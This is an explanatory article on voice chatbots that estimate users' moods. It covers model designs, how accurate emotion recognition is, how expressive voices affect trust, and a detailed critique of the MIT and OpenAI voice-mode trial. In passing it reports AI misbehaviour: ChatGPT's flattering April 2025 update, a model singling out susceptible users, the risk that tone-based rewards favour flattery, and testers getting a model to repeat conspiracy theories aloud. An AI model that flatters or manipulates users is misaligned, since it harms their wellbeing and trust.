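When someone says "I'm fine" aloud to a chatbot, newer voice systems can use cues missing from typed text, such as pitch, volume, pace or a sigh, to guess the speaker's mood and answer in a fitting tone. Many people now speak to chatbots. The Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, and 63 per cent of users talk to it directly, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026). More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), though that figure includes dictation, which only turns speech into text.

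### From a chain of models to a single one

The original ChatGPT Voice ran three models in a row. The first transcribed the user's speech, the second wrote a reply, and the third read it aloud. *TASTE2* (2026) points out that emotion, prosody and speaking rate cannot influence the language model in such a chain, because only text passes between the parts. Each handover also slowed the conversation.

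A direct speech model takes in audio and produces audio. An encoder turns each short slice of sound into a list of numbers, which can carry tone as well as words. A component called a projector converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for text. To reply, the model predicts codes for short slices of sound, much as a text model predicts fragments of words, and a decoder turns the codes into speech. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, handled audio within a single model in this way.

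Some systems combine the two designs. *FireRedChat* (2025) describes one in which the language model takes in audio directly but a separate text-to-speech system turns its reply into speech. The user's tone still reaches the language model, and the developers can improve each part independently.

Advanced Voice Mode still waited for a silence before answering, so it could mistake a thinking pause or a burst of background noise for the end of the user's turn. GPT-Live, which replaced it as ChatGPT's default voice system in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it processes incoming sound while speaking. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, wait, interrupt or use a tool. It passes harder questions to a text model in the background and keeps talking in the meantime, so the substance of a reply and its manner can come from different models.

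### How software estimates a mood

The simplest voice-based systems measure pitch, energy (roughly, loudness) and pace. In an invented example, a user's pitch normally varies by 80 hertz within a sentence. When the user says "I'm fine", it varies by only 15 hertz, and the words are quieter and slower than usual. This narrow range of pitch is much of what people mean when they call a voice flat.

The software then turns the measurements into a mood. It can choose from a list of labels, such as anger, sadness or joy, or rate the voice on two scales, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how energised the person is). If both scales run from −1 to 1, the flat "I'm fine" might get −0.3 for valence and −0.6 for arousal. Joy and rage both make people speak louder and faster, so loudness and pace are better guides to arousal than to valence.

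Newer systems learn for themselves which properties of the sound matter. One example is *Empathic-Insight-Voice-Small*, an openly available set of models from LAION, a non-profit research group. A speech recognition model converts a clip into numbers, and separate small networks then score the clip on each of more than 40 emotions and other attributes. LAION trained them on about 5,000 hours of synthetic voice acting and a similar amount of real-world speech.

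The meaning of an emotion score depends on where the training labels came from. A model trained on acted speech learns how people perform sadness, while one trained on listeners' judgements learns what sounds sad to others. VentureBeat's *Who needs GPT-4o Voice Mode?* reports that Hume AI, which sells voice systems to developers, matched recordings with the speakers' own reports of their emotions. Self-reports should be closer to what people felt, although people who hide their feelings from friends may also hide them in a survey.

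Software usually estimates mood from a face by detecting muscle movements. Psychologists have a standard catalogue, the Facial Action Coding System, that numbers each visible movement. A broad smile combines number 6, raised cheeks, with number 12, lip corners pulled up and back. The software locates points on the face, estimates the strength of each movement, and maps the combination to an emotion. Someone saying "I'm fine" might smile with the mouth but not the cheeks, which many people read as polite rather than happy.

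### Following "I'm fine" through both designs

Here is how a chain and a direct model might handle the flat "I'm fine". The replies are invented.

| Step | Chain of three models | Direct speech model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What reaches the language model | The text "I'm fine." | Numbers that represent the words and the flat, quiet voice |
| What it can infer from this input | The user is well | The user may be tired, sad, bored or busy |
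| Reply | "Great! What shall we do today?" | "Okay. You sound a bit tired, though. Long day?" |
| Delivery | The voice's usual bright tone | Quieter and slower |

The chain can still pick up some signs of mood. If the user mentioned a funeral two minutes earlier, the language model may infer from the words alone that the user is not "fine". A developer can also run a separate mood classifier on the recording and add its estimate to the transcript.

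The direct model often fails to use the vocal cues it receives. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) traced emotion, speaking rate and similar cues through several audio-language models. All of them represented these cues strongly in the encoder, but the later stages often did not use them. A likely reason is that developers train these models mainly to recover text. Such a model might well give the same cheerful reply as the chain.

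*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same problem and proposes that developers train a model on one sentence spoken in several ways, including sarcastically, so that it can never find the right answer from the words alone. The paper also gives a reason to test models on natural speech. When the researchers erased acoustic information inside a speech model called Ultravox, its performance fell by 15.7 per cent on synthetic speech but by only 3.1 per cent on natural speech. They suspect that quirks of the synthetic audio caused part of the larger drop. If so, tests with synthetic voices would overstate how much the model relies on tone.

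The choice between a chain and a direct model may matter little for most requests. *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) found that a simple chain performed about as well as two direct models, GLM-4-Voice and MiniCPM, and did significantly worse only on questions that depended on stress or tone. Direct models have improved since then, and a chain should still struggle with a sentence like "I'm fine", whose meaning depends on tone.

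### How a system laughs, hesitates and interrupts

In a chain, the language model can write a stage direction and the text-to-speech system can perform it. ElevenLabs' Eleven v3, for example, accepts bracketed cues for laughs, sighs and whispers. This works if the text-to-speech system learned from recordings of laughter with transcripts that marked the laughs. But a transcript of the user's speech usually omits laughter, so the chain may miss the user's laughter even after a well-timed joke.

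A direct model can laugh, sigh or say "um" without a written cue. It produces these sounds as sequences of audio codes, which it can learn from recordings of people making them. Developers can influence how often this happens. With GPT-Live-1, they set the tone, pace and conversational style in the system prompt, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

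Gemini and its users can interrupt each other. When a user talks over Gemini, software detects the speech and discards the rest of the reply. The conversation history keeps only what Gemini had already sent, according to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*. Developers can adjust how long a silence must last before the system treats the user's turn as over, and one of the guide's sample settings is a tenth of a second. A short wait makes the system feel responsive but can cut off someone who hesitates before admitting that something is wrong.

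Hume AI's *Introducing Hume's Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) API* describes using the user's tone of voice to judge whether they have finished speaking. English speakers often let their pitch fall at the end of a statement and hold it level when they have more to say, so pitch can help distinguish a finished statement from a pause. OpenAI reports that Speak, a language-tutoring company, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less than earlier turn-based systems. GPT-Live also says "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is talking, as an attentive person would.

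Response times are now close to those of people, who typically leave about 0.2 seconds between turns. Gemini 4 Live, which Google released on 2 December 2026, starts speaking after 0.39 seconds, less than a third of the time its predecessor took (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*). Most of these features have a practical use. A tutor that interrupts or a telephone agent that pauses for two seconds annoys users, whether or not anyone wants it to seem human.

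### What the makers say their products do

In May 2025, Google announced "affective dialog", an early feature in which the model "detects emotion in the user’s voice and responds appropriately", according to the announcement reproduced in AI Singapore's *Updates to Gemini 2.5 from Google DeepMind* (2025). Developers had to turn the feature on, and Gemini would then adapt its style to the expression and tone of the input. Google's emotion-sensing voice mode is now at issue in the Gavalas lawsuit.

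On 13 December 2026, Google will discontinue the Gemini 2.5 model that offers the named feature, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, did not support the setting at launch, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* instructs developers to remove it from their code. But Google also wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* that the newer model was better at recognising pitch and pace, and at adjusting to users who sounded frustrated or confused. A direct model can respond to mood without a separate feature, so a product that lacks the setting may still respond to how people sound.

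Android Authority's *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human* reported in November 2025 that a more expressive Gemini Live was reaching consumers' phones, probably using Gemini 2.5's direct audio model. The article doesn't establish whether Google had turned on affective dialog in the app.

Hume AI's main selling point is responding to the user's mood. Its Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) continuously measures the tune, rhythm and timbre of the user's speech and uses the results to guide what it says and how it says it. Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)* gives the examples of an apologetic tone for a frustrated user and sympathy for a sad one. If a user said "I'm fine" in a flat voice, EVI would receive measurements of the voice as well as the words.

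OpenAI's launch material for GPT-Live emphasises timing and natural conversation but does not list emotion recognition as a feature. A model that processes audio directly may still pick up the user's mood from it.

Few deployed chatbots are known to read emotions from faces. Google describes affective dialog as responding to the user's voice, and OpenAI launched GPT-Live without video. One exception is Tavus, which sells video agents to businesses and markets a perception model, Raven, that interprets users' expressions. General-purpose models that accept camera images can comment on a visible smile or frown without a dedicated feature. Users of ChatGPT's older voice modes can still share video, and McNeal reports that Gemini 4 Live adds "proactive video" for developers.

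Technical limits make faces harder to read than voices. The Gemini 2.5 models accept at most one video frame per second, according to Google's developer guide. An expression that lasts half a second has about an even chance of falling between frames, and a single frame cannot show whether a smile is forming or fading.

### Adapting to a mood, remembering it and training on it

A system adapts in the moment when it softens its voice because the user sounds sad and then discards its estimate of the user's mood. Google and Hume both document this.

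A system could also remember moods. It could save a note that the user has sounded low every evening this week, and mention it on Friday. That might help the user notice a pattern, but it would also create a record of their emotional life that the company could use for other purposes. Developers who build on EVI receive a stream of measurements that they could store. ChatGPT Voice supports memory, but OpenAI does not specify whether that includes how a user sounded.

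A company could also train a model by rewarding replies after which users sounded happier. Hume AI comes closest to describing this in its marketing. Its *Emotional intelligence for any application* carries the slogan "Optimize for happiness", and the company says it trained its speech-language model on "millions of human interactions", but neither phrase specifies what the training rewarded. There is no comparable evidence that Google or OpenAI rewards its voice models for improving users' moods.

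Using tone of voice as feedback would appeal to developers because every spoken answer has a tone, whereas users rarely leave a heart on a reply. It might make a chatbot friendlier, as selecting for joyful answers did with BlenderBot, but it could also reward flattery, which makes people sound happy too. Tone could also give a model the kind of cue that Williams and colleagues' model used to single out susceptible users.

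### How well expressions reveal emotions

All of these uses assume that outward signs are a good guide to what people feel. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for this assumption in facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that the links are too weak for anyone to infer an emotion confidently from a facial movement.

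A system can measure a facial movement accurately and still be wrong about the emotion. Adults scowl in only about 30 per cent of episodes of anger, so software that detects anger by looking for scowls will miss most episodes. People also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache, so many of the scowls it detects will not be signs of anger. How people express an emotion also varies between cultures, situations, and people in the same situation.

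In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition* (2020), Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues ran eight commercial programs on videos of people's faces. The programs identified the intended emotion in 48 to 62 per cent of cases, and human observers did better. The best programs came close to human performance on posed expressions, but accuracy was lower for spontaneous ones, the kind a chatbot's camera would capture.

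Reading mood from a voice has similar problems, because a flat "I'm fine" can come from grief, a head cold or reading email while talking. In 2025, the speech conference Interspeech held a competition to recognise eight emotional states in natural rather than acted recordings. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng et al., 2025) describes one of the top three entries, which scored a little over 0.4 on a measure that gives each emotion equal weight, where 1 is perfect. The emotion labels came from listeners, so the score doesn't show how well the system recognised what the speakers felt.

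Errors can also fall unevenly across groups. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran two commercial face-reading services on photographs of 400 professional basketball players. One service scored black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. The other scored them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. The study shows that a good average score can hide a consistent error about one group. Both services have changed since then, and the study does not show how current voice models treat different accents or ages.

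Developers could fairly reply that a chatbot has more evidence of a user's mood than a face-reading program does, because it has the user's words, voice and earlier conversation. It can also ask, "You sound tired, is that right?", so the user can correct a wrong guess that would otherwise stay hidden.

However, more context doesn't guarantee that a model will use tone. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes a comparison of how speech-language models and trained human raters judged synthetic voices. The models agreed well with the raters on clear-cut matters such as pronunciation but less well on subjective ones, and they sometimes appeared to infer emotion from the text. A system that does this will be least reliable when people's words don't match their feelings, such as when they say they are fine but are not.

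### How laughter and expressive speech affect people

A human-sounding voice can make people believe that a person created the words they hear. Schroeder and Epley (2016), in *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, had people read or hear the same material and guess whether a person or a computer had created it. Those who heard a voice were more likely to guess a person, even when a computer had created the script. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed natural variation in pace and intonation, which suggests that expressiveness mattered more than sound alone.

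Laughter is harder to add convincingly, because laughing at the wrong moment is worse than staying silent. Inoue, Lala and Kawahara (2022), of Kyoto University, built a system for an android called Erica and described it in *Can a robot laugh with you?* They trained it on more than 80 speed-dating conversations in which actresses had spoken through the robot. The system works in three steps:

1. It detects that the person has laughed.
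2. It predicts whether joining in would be appropriate. A nervous laugh about a failed exam may not invite one in return.
3. It chooses between a loud, mirthful laugh and a soft, polite one.

More than 130 people listened to short dialogues with the robot Erica and rated three versions of the system: one that laughed selectively, one that never laughed, and one that answered every laugh with a polite laugh. The selective version scored highest on empathy, naturalness, human-likeness and understanding. Because it outscored the version that answered every laugh, laughter alone did not account for the benefit.

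The raters were listening to someone else's conversation, and people can rate a conversation differently when they take part in it. Cohn, Chen and Yu (2019) found such a difference in *A Large-Scale User Study of an Alexa Prize Chatbot*. They added interjections such as "Wow!" and fillers such as "um" to a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa and collected ratings from 5,527 conversations with users. Interjections and fillers each raised the ratings, and using both raised them further. When outside listeners judged recorded conversations, interjections still raised the ratings but fillers did not. Listening studies may therefore underestimate how much users like fillers in their own conversations.

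Trusting a voice is different from liking it, and Torre, Goslin and White (2020) measured trust by behaviour in *If your device could smile*. Participants played an investment game with a virtual partner, deciding how much money to hand over in the hope of a return. They invested more when the partner's voice had been recorded while the speaker smiled. The advantage persisted even when the partner kept returning too little, giving participants clear evidence that it was untrustworthy, which is troubling for products that give advice.

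For current products, the best evidence of appeal comes from their makers. OpenAI reports that in conversations of five to ten minutes, people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode on flow, turn-taking and naturalness. The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of an "mhmm" or a warmer tone. None of these studies lasted long enough to measure attachment.

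### OpenAI's warning about emotional reliance

The *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on its first direct speech model, has a section on "anthropomorphization and emotional reliance". During early testing, some people used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases seemed harmless but that the longer-term effects needed study. It suggested that such relationships might help lonely people while reducing their need for human company. It also noted that people can interrupt the model whenever they like, and might carry this habit into conversations with other people.

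The warning was a forecast based on a few remarks and included no measure of how common such bonds were. The warning shows that OpenAI had identified the risk by the launch, eight months before the flattering April 2025 update.

The same document is also relevant to delusions, because OpenAI's testers got the model to repeat conspiracy theories aloud, and some worried that an emotive or emphatic delivery would make the theories more persuasive. OpenAI tested the voice's persuasiveness with over 3,800 people, but the test concerned party preference and compared the model's voice with human voices. It therefore could not show whether emotive delivery makes the model's false claims more convincing.

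OpenAI now also tests its voice models for emotional reliance. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports results on recordings from real users, chosen because the previous models had handled such cases imperfectly. On emotional reliance, where a higher score is better, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its predecessor scored 0.88. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that the more natural system is safer in this respect. In a second set of tests, which used synthetic speech, the new models did as well as the old ones or better.

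OpenAI says the first test involved transcribing the recordings before generating and grading the replies. If the model saw only the transcripts, the test would miss any effect of the user's tone. Grading only the text of the replies would also miss the effect of a tender voice. OpenAI has also begun monitoring emotional reliance over a longer period after release, which is better suited to finding bonds that form slowly.

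### Noticing distress that words hide

The strongest reason to build mood sensing is that people in trouble often say they are fine. A text chatbot has to take those words at face value unless something else in the conversation contradicts them. A voice system might detect that a usually lively user has become slow and quiet, and ask about it unprompted.

Voices do carry some information about mood. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals Consistent With Moderate to Severe Depression*, Mazur and colleagues (2025) compared a commercial tool's analysis of at least 25 seconds of free speech with the results of a standard depression questionnaire. The tool flagged about 71 per cent of people whose answers indicated moderate or severe depression, and correctly cleared about 74 per cent of the others.

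Whether that is good enough depends on how the system responds. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are depressed. The tool would flag about 71 of them, along with roughly 240 people who are not depressed, so about three in four alarms would be false. If the system responds with a gentle question, a false alarm does little harm and 71 depressed people get a chance to talk. If it rings a relative or locks the account, most of the people affected will not be depressed. Two words spoken flatly also provide far less evidence than 25 seconds of speech.

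How the system responds after the question matters as much as the question itself. GPT-Live can steer a reply while the model is speaking, show crisis resources, or end a voice conversation in higher-risk cases. Ending the conversation may stop a harmful exchange, but it also leaves a distressed person without the voice they were talking to. A system that notices sadness can use that signal to encourage the user to call a friend, or to become so comforting that the user stays until three in the morning.

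## The four-week trial of ChatGPT's voice mode

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode to test whether a human-like voice makes people lonelier or more dependent on a chatbot. In their first analysis, people who used voice seemed to do better than people who typed, but the researchers have since revised that analysis and no longer find a significant effect of voice. They still find that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this is only a correlation.

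### How the trial worked

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They recruited 2,539 people online and gave them ChatGPT accounts set up for the study. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and could use it for longer. Those who finished received $100.

The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The two voices were the same product with different system prompts. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reproduces both prompts. The engaging prompt told ChatGPT to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express its feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions. The neutral prompt told it to be "formal, composed, and efficient"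 and to keep an even tone whatever the user's emotional state.

The researchers also randomised what people talked about. One third received a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory. Another third received a practical topic, such as learning to budget, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. The three modes and three conversation types made nine groups, which averaged 109 people each by the end.

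Only 981 people, or 39 per cent of those recruited, finished the trial. To count as finishing, they had to complete the surveys, avoid missing more than three daily tasks in a row, and hold at least ten conversations in their assigned mode. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but dropouts can undo this. If people who found the engaging voice irritating gave up, those who remained would be the ones it suited. The nine groups were similar in size at the end, which is mildly reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have dropped out of each one.

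Four questionnaires measured the outcomes.

| Outcome | What the questions cover | Scale | First measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | Feeling isolated or short of company | 1 to 4 | Start of trial |
| Socialising | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | Start of trial |
| Emotional dependence | Longing, loss of autonomy, self-deception | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use | Preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

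The dependence questionnaire adapts a scale psychologists developed for dependence on a partner, so its questions concern much stronger feelings than liking a product. Because participants first answered it after a week of using the chatbot, the trial cannot show how much their dependence changed during that week. If an engaging voice increased dependence in the first few days, the week 1 scores would already include that effect.

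### How long people talked

People in the text group used ChatGPT for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 minutes in the neutral voice group and 6.16 in the engaging voice group. Over four weeks, the engaging voice group spent about 50 minutes more with the chatbot than the text group did.

Some of that gap may come from how the researchers estimated time. They counted the time between two messages if the second came within a minute of the first, and 15 seconds otherwise. Three minutes spent typing a long question would therefore count as 15 seconds, while speaking the same question in short pieces would count for most of the time it took. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to underestimate use and could do so more for text. The text group's average was below the required five minutes, which fits with an undercount.

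The two voice groups are easier to compare because participants in both spoke. The engaging voice group talked for about 11 per cent longer than the neutral voice group, or 36 seconds a day. A few sentences in the system prompt produced this small increase. Chai's best reward model increased conversation length by much more, but Chai's users had come to the app for companionship, while the trial's participants were paid $100 to take part.

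### The voice advantage and its disappearance

In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues compared participants' scores at the end of the trial, controlling for how long each person had used the chatbot. Both voice groups reported less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than the text group.

That advantage shrank as use increased. A simplified version of the calculation shows what this means:

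score = a + b × voice + c × minutes + d × (voice × minutes)

Here "voice" is 1 for people in a voice group and 0 for those in the text group, and "minutes" is daily use. At a given level of use, the predicted difference between voice and text users' scores is b + d × minutes. Suppose that for loneliness b is −0.20 and d is 0.02 (invented figures). Voice users would then score 0.10 points lower than text users at five minutes a day and 0.10 points higher at fifteen, and the two groups would have equal scores at ten.

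The reversal was clearest for the neutral voice. Among heavy users of the chatbot, those with the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than those with text. The trial did not test why. One possible reason is that a distant voice becomes frustrating over long conversations.

The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), withdraws these findings. According to its abstract, the researchers detected no significant effects of mode or conversation type on any of the four outcomes. Articles reporting that voice mode reduces loneliness, or that the neutral voice causes problematic use, may be relying on the earlier version.

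The revised abstract does not explain the change, but a regression table in the first version may. The table lists 4,896 degrees of freedom, a figure that is normally slightly lower than the number of independent observations. The trial had 981 participants, so the figure should have been below 981. It is almost exactly five times that number, which suggests that the analysis used five rows of data for each person.

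If the analysis treated those rows as five separate people, its margins of error could have been too narrow by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. At that limit, a difference that seemed to be three standard errors from zero, normally considered significant, would be only about 1.3 standard errors away and could easily be due to chance. This is an inference from the table, and the researchers may have had other reasons for revising their results. A separate analysis of the weekly surveys in the first version also gave reason for caution, because it found no significant effect of mode.

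The trial found no significant effect of voice, which is good evidence against a large average effect from about five minutes a day, but it could easily have missed a small one. With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of two modes would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary between people). Adjusting for people's starting scores would raise that chance somewhat.

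### Why holding time constant can mislead

Even with correct margins of error, the first version's comparison would have been hard to interpret because it held constant the time people spent with the chatbot. People in the voice groups spent longer with it, apparently because they had voice, and adjusting for something that the treatment changes can create a difference where none exists.

Suppose there are only two kinds of people, lonely and not lonely, and that lonely people talk for two minutes longer each day. Suppose also that voice adds two minutes to everyone's use but doesn't affect loneliness.

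| Invented daily use | Text | Voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who are not lonely | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Lonely people | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |

Among people who use the chatbot for six minutes a day, all the text users are lonely and none of the voice users are. An analyst who holds time constant would conclude that voice prevents loneliness, although in this example voice has no effect on it. The undercount of typing time would distort the comparison further, because a text user with six recorded minutes may have spent eight.

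Adjusting for time spent can also hide harm, because it removes from the comparison any increase in dependence that voice causes by getting people to talk for longer. A company deciding whether to offer voice needs to know the total effect, including any from extra use. The most direct way to estimate it is to compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they talked.

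### Heavy use and worse outcomes

In both versions of the paper, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever mode they had. Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten equal groups by how long they used it. By the end of the trial, the heaviest users socialised less than at the start, and their emotional dependence and problematic use had increased.

Across the whole sample, the correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and change in socialising was fairly weak, at −0.217. Differences in use therefore accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in that change. Much of the rest presumably came from events unrelated to ChatGPT and from imprecision in the questionnaire.

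Participants were randomly assigned a mode but chose how much to use ChatGPT, so random assignment does not help to explain this result. Heavy use may have displaced time with friends. But a shrinking social life may also have caused heavy use, for example if someone started talking to ChatGPT more after a friend moved away in the second week. Adjusting for how sociable participants were at the start would not rule this out, because the friend left later.

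People who socialised less at the start used the chatbot slightly more during the trial, with a correlation of −0.09. They also tended to socialise more by the end, which seems odd if heavy use reduces socialising. Phang and colleagues suggest this may be regression to the mean. Someone who fills in a questionnaire during an unusually quiet week will probably report more contact a month later, whether or not they use a chatbot.

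Fang and colleagues also found more dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it. This fits Akbulut and colleagues' theory that trust and a feeling of closeness lead people to rely on a system. But the association could equally arise because people who come to depend on a chatbot also come to trust it.

A trial could test the effect of usage time by randomly assigning it, for example limiting one group to five minutes a day and asking another to talk for an hour. That would be more expensive, and an ethics board might hesitate if the researchers expected the longer conversations to cause harm.

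### What the trial could not separate

On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks but socialised less. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. People's answers might have changed anyway because of the season, or because they were filling in the same questionnaires again.

A smaller trial did include people without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 183 people for three weeks. Some talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, while the others played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but the trial was probably too small to detect an effect on loneliness of less than about 0.4 standard deviations. Chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially after one week and after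 two, whereas one would expect a weaker desire if the chatbot were replacing people.

The comparison of voice with text in the MIT and OpenAI trial has a different problem, because the wording changed along with the sound. In automated checks of the conversations, ChatGPT showed more signs of emotion in text than in either the engaging or the neutral voice mode. A cheerful sound may therefore have come with less emotional wording, and their effects could have cancelled out. To separate these effects, researchers would need to give text users the engaging and neutral prompts too, or have the same words read aloud in different tones. Other researchers have varied friendliness in text alone.

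The difference between the two voices had little effect on how people talked. ChatGPT expressed more emotion with the engaging prompt than with the neutral one, but users did not clearly respond with more emotion. People in the voice groups could also type to ChatGPT whenever they liked, which reduced the difference between the voice and text groups.

Many participants also used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes, whereas the New York Times described people in crisis who had talked to it for many hours a day. They often discussed topics they had not chosen, and could not pick the chatbot's voice. Nearly 70 per cent of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, so some of their reactions may have been to its novelty. The trial ended before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering, and OpenAI has since replaced Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live,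 which sounds more natural.

Perhaps the most serious limit is that few heavy users took part. The top tenth by time spent contains only about 98 people, or roughly 33 per mode if evenly spread. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The most common assignment in the top tenth was the engaging voice with no set topic. An expressive voice may encourage some people to talk for hours if they can choose the subject, but with so few people, the pattern could also be chance.

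### Emotional use among ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

Phang and colleagues analysed more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations to study people who use voice by choice. Each day they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode to a group of "power users", and followed everyone in the group from then on. They compared this group with randomly chosen users of the same mode.

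To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. A language model classified the transcripts using set questions, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support or whether ChatGPT had used a pet name. Because the model processed only text, it would have missed distress that was audible in a user's voice but not evident from their words.

Power users' conversations contained more emotional content than the random users' on every measure, and ChatGPT used pet names with them more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues also ranked about 6,000 power users, all of whom spoke mainly English, by how often each sign of emotional content appeared in their conversations. On most measures, the sign appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the typical power user's conversations, or in none. It appeared regularly only among the top tenth, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of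 their conversations.

An average across all users would hide a small group who often turn to ChatGPT for comfort. Suppose 990 of 1,000 users never seek comfort from it and the other 10 do so in half their conversations. If everyone has the same number of conversations, only 0.5 per cent of all conversations would involve seeking comfort. A company could conclude from that figure that emotional use barely exists, although ten people regularly rely on the chatbot for comfort.

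The researchers also followed the power users for about three months. Most changed little or showed fewer emotional signs, while a small group showed more. Because people were already heavy users when they joined the study, the researchers could not see how their habit began. OpenAI also lacked information about their lives, so it could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something like a divorce had caused an increase.

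Some users also answered a survey, which received 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them, though only a minority in either group considered it a friend. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed many of the heaviest voice users.

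### Why voice users seem more emotional

When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users' conversations were more emotional. In an earlier sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs had appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. The researchers concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

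In the same sample, conversations in ChatGPT's older voice mode, the chain of three models that could not hear the user's tone, contained slightly more emotional signs than those in Advanced Voice Mode. This is another reason to doubt that expressive sound was responsible. Advanced Voice Mode was new, and people may not have got used to it yet, but its greater expressiveness did not immediately increase emotional talk.

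People tend to choose voice for emotional conversations, but it could still harm them. Someone who already wants companionship may respond to a tender voice differently from someone paid to discuss budgeting with it. The trial's results are averaged across all participants, and the researchers did not specifically study vulnerable users.

### Later evidence on voice and on changing preferences

Later reviews of voice systems and loneliness have focused on older people, and their results are inconclusive. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a meta-analysis, pooled three randomised trials with 190 participants. On average, the systems reduced loneliness by 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23. The systems could therefore be very helpful or quite harmful, and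 the three trials' results differed so much that their average means little.

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes more encouraging studies. Among 291 older people living alone, those who often used an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later, though participants chose how much to use it. In a 12-week study of 50 older people with chronic pain, loneliness fell significantly in a group that followed an enhanced routine with a voice assistant twice a day. The comparison group also used a voice assistant, so the study does not show whether text would have worked as well. Speech may still be more practical for people who find typing difficult.

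*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the MIT and OpenAI trial to examine whom people would rather talk to, which the original four questionnaires did not cover. It found that participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI over the 28 days, but only when their conversations turned personal. If this is right, a person's feelings about confiding in other people can change without any detectable change in loneliness or dependence.

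Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then chatted by text for five minutes with one or the other, assigned at random. Only those who had chosen an AI rated its support as better than a human's. Yet talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had first chosen a human.

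That increase occurred within five minutes and without voice. The experiment compared AI with a stranger recruited for the same study, who may have been a poor substitute for a friend. A stated preference for AI is not necessarily harmful, since someone with nobody to confide in may benefit from finding another option. The concern is that people with friends may gradually stop turning to them, and a month is probably too short to see whether they do.

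## Two experiments that made models warmer

The voice trial could not separate the effects of a warm voice from those of warm wording. Two other studies used text alone and changed only how friendly the model was. One followed people for four weeks and found that friendlier models made them sadder to stop talking but brought no lasting benefit. The other found that training models to be warm made them less accurate, especially when users expressed sadness.

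### A dial for friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking model jokes, simulates emotion, claims life experiences, gradually reveals things about itself and signals that it cares about the user.

The researchers produced this behaviour with a steering vector, a direction that software adds to the model's internal activity. They chose this over a system prompt because users can get a model to abandon its instructions. In simulated conversations, asking prompted models to be less friendly cut their relationship-seeking scores by about 4 points on a ten-point scale.

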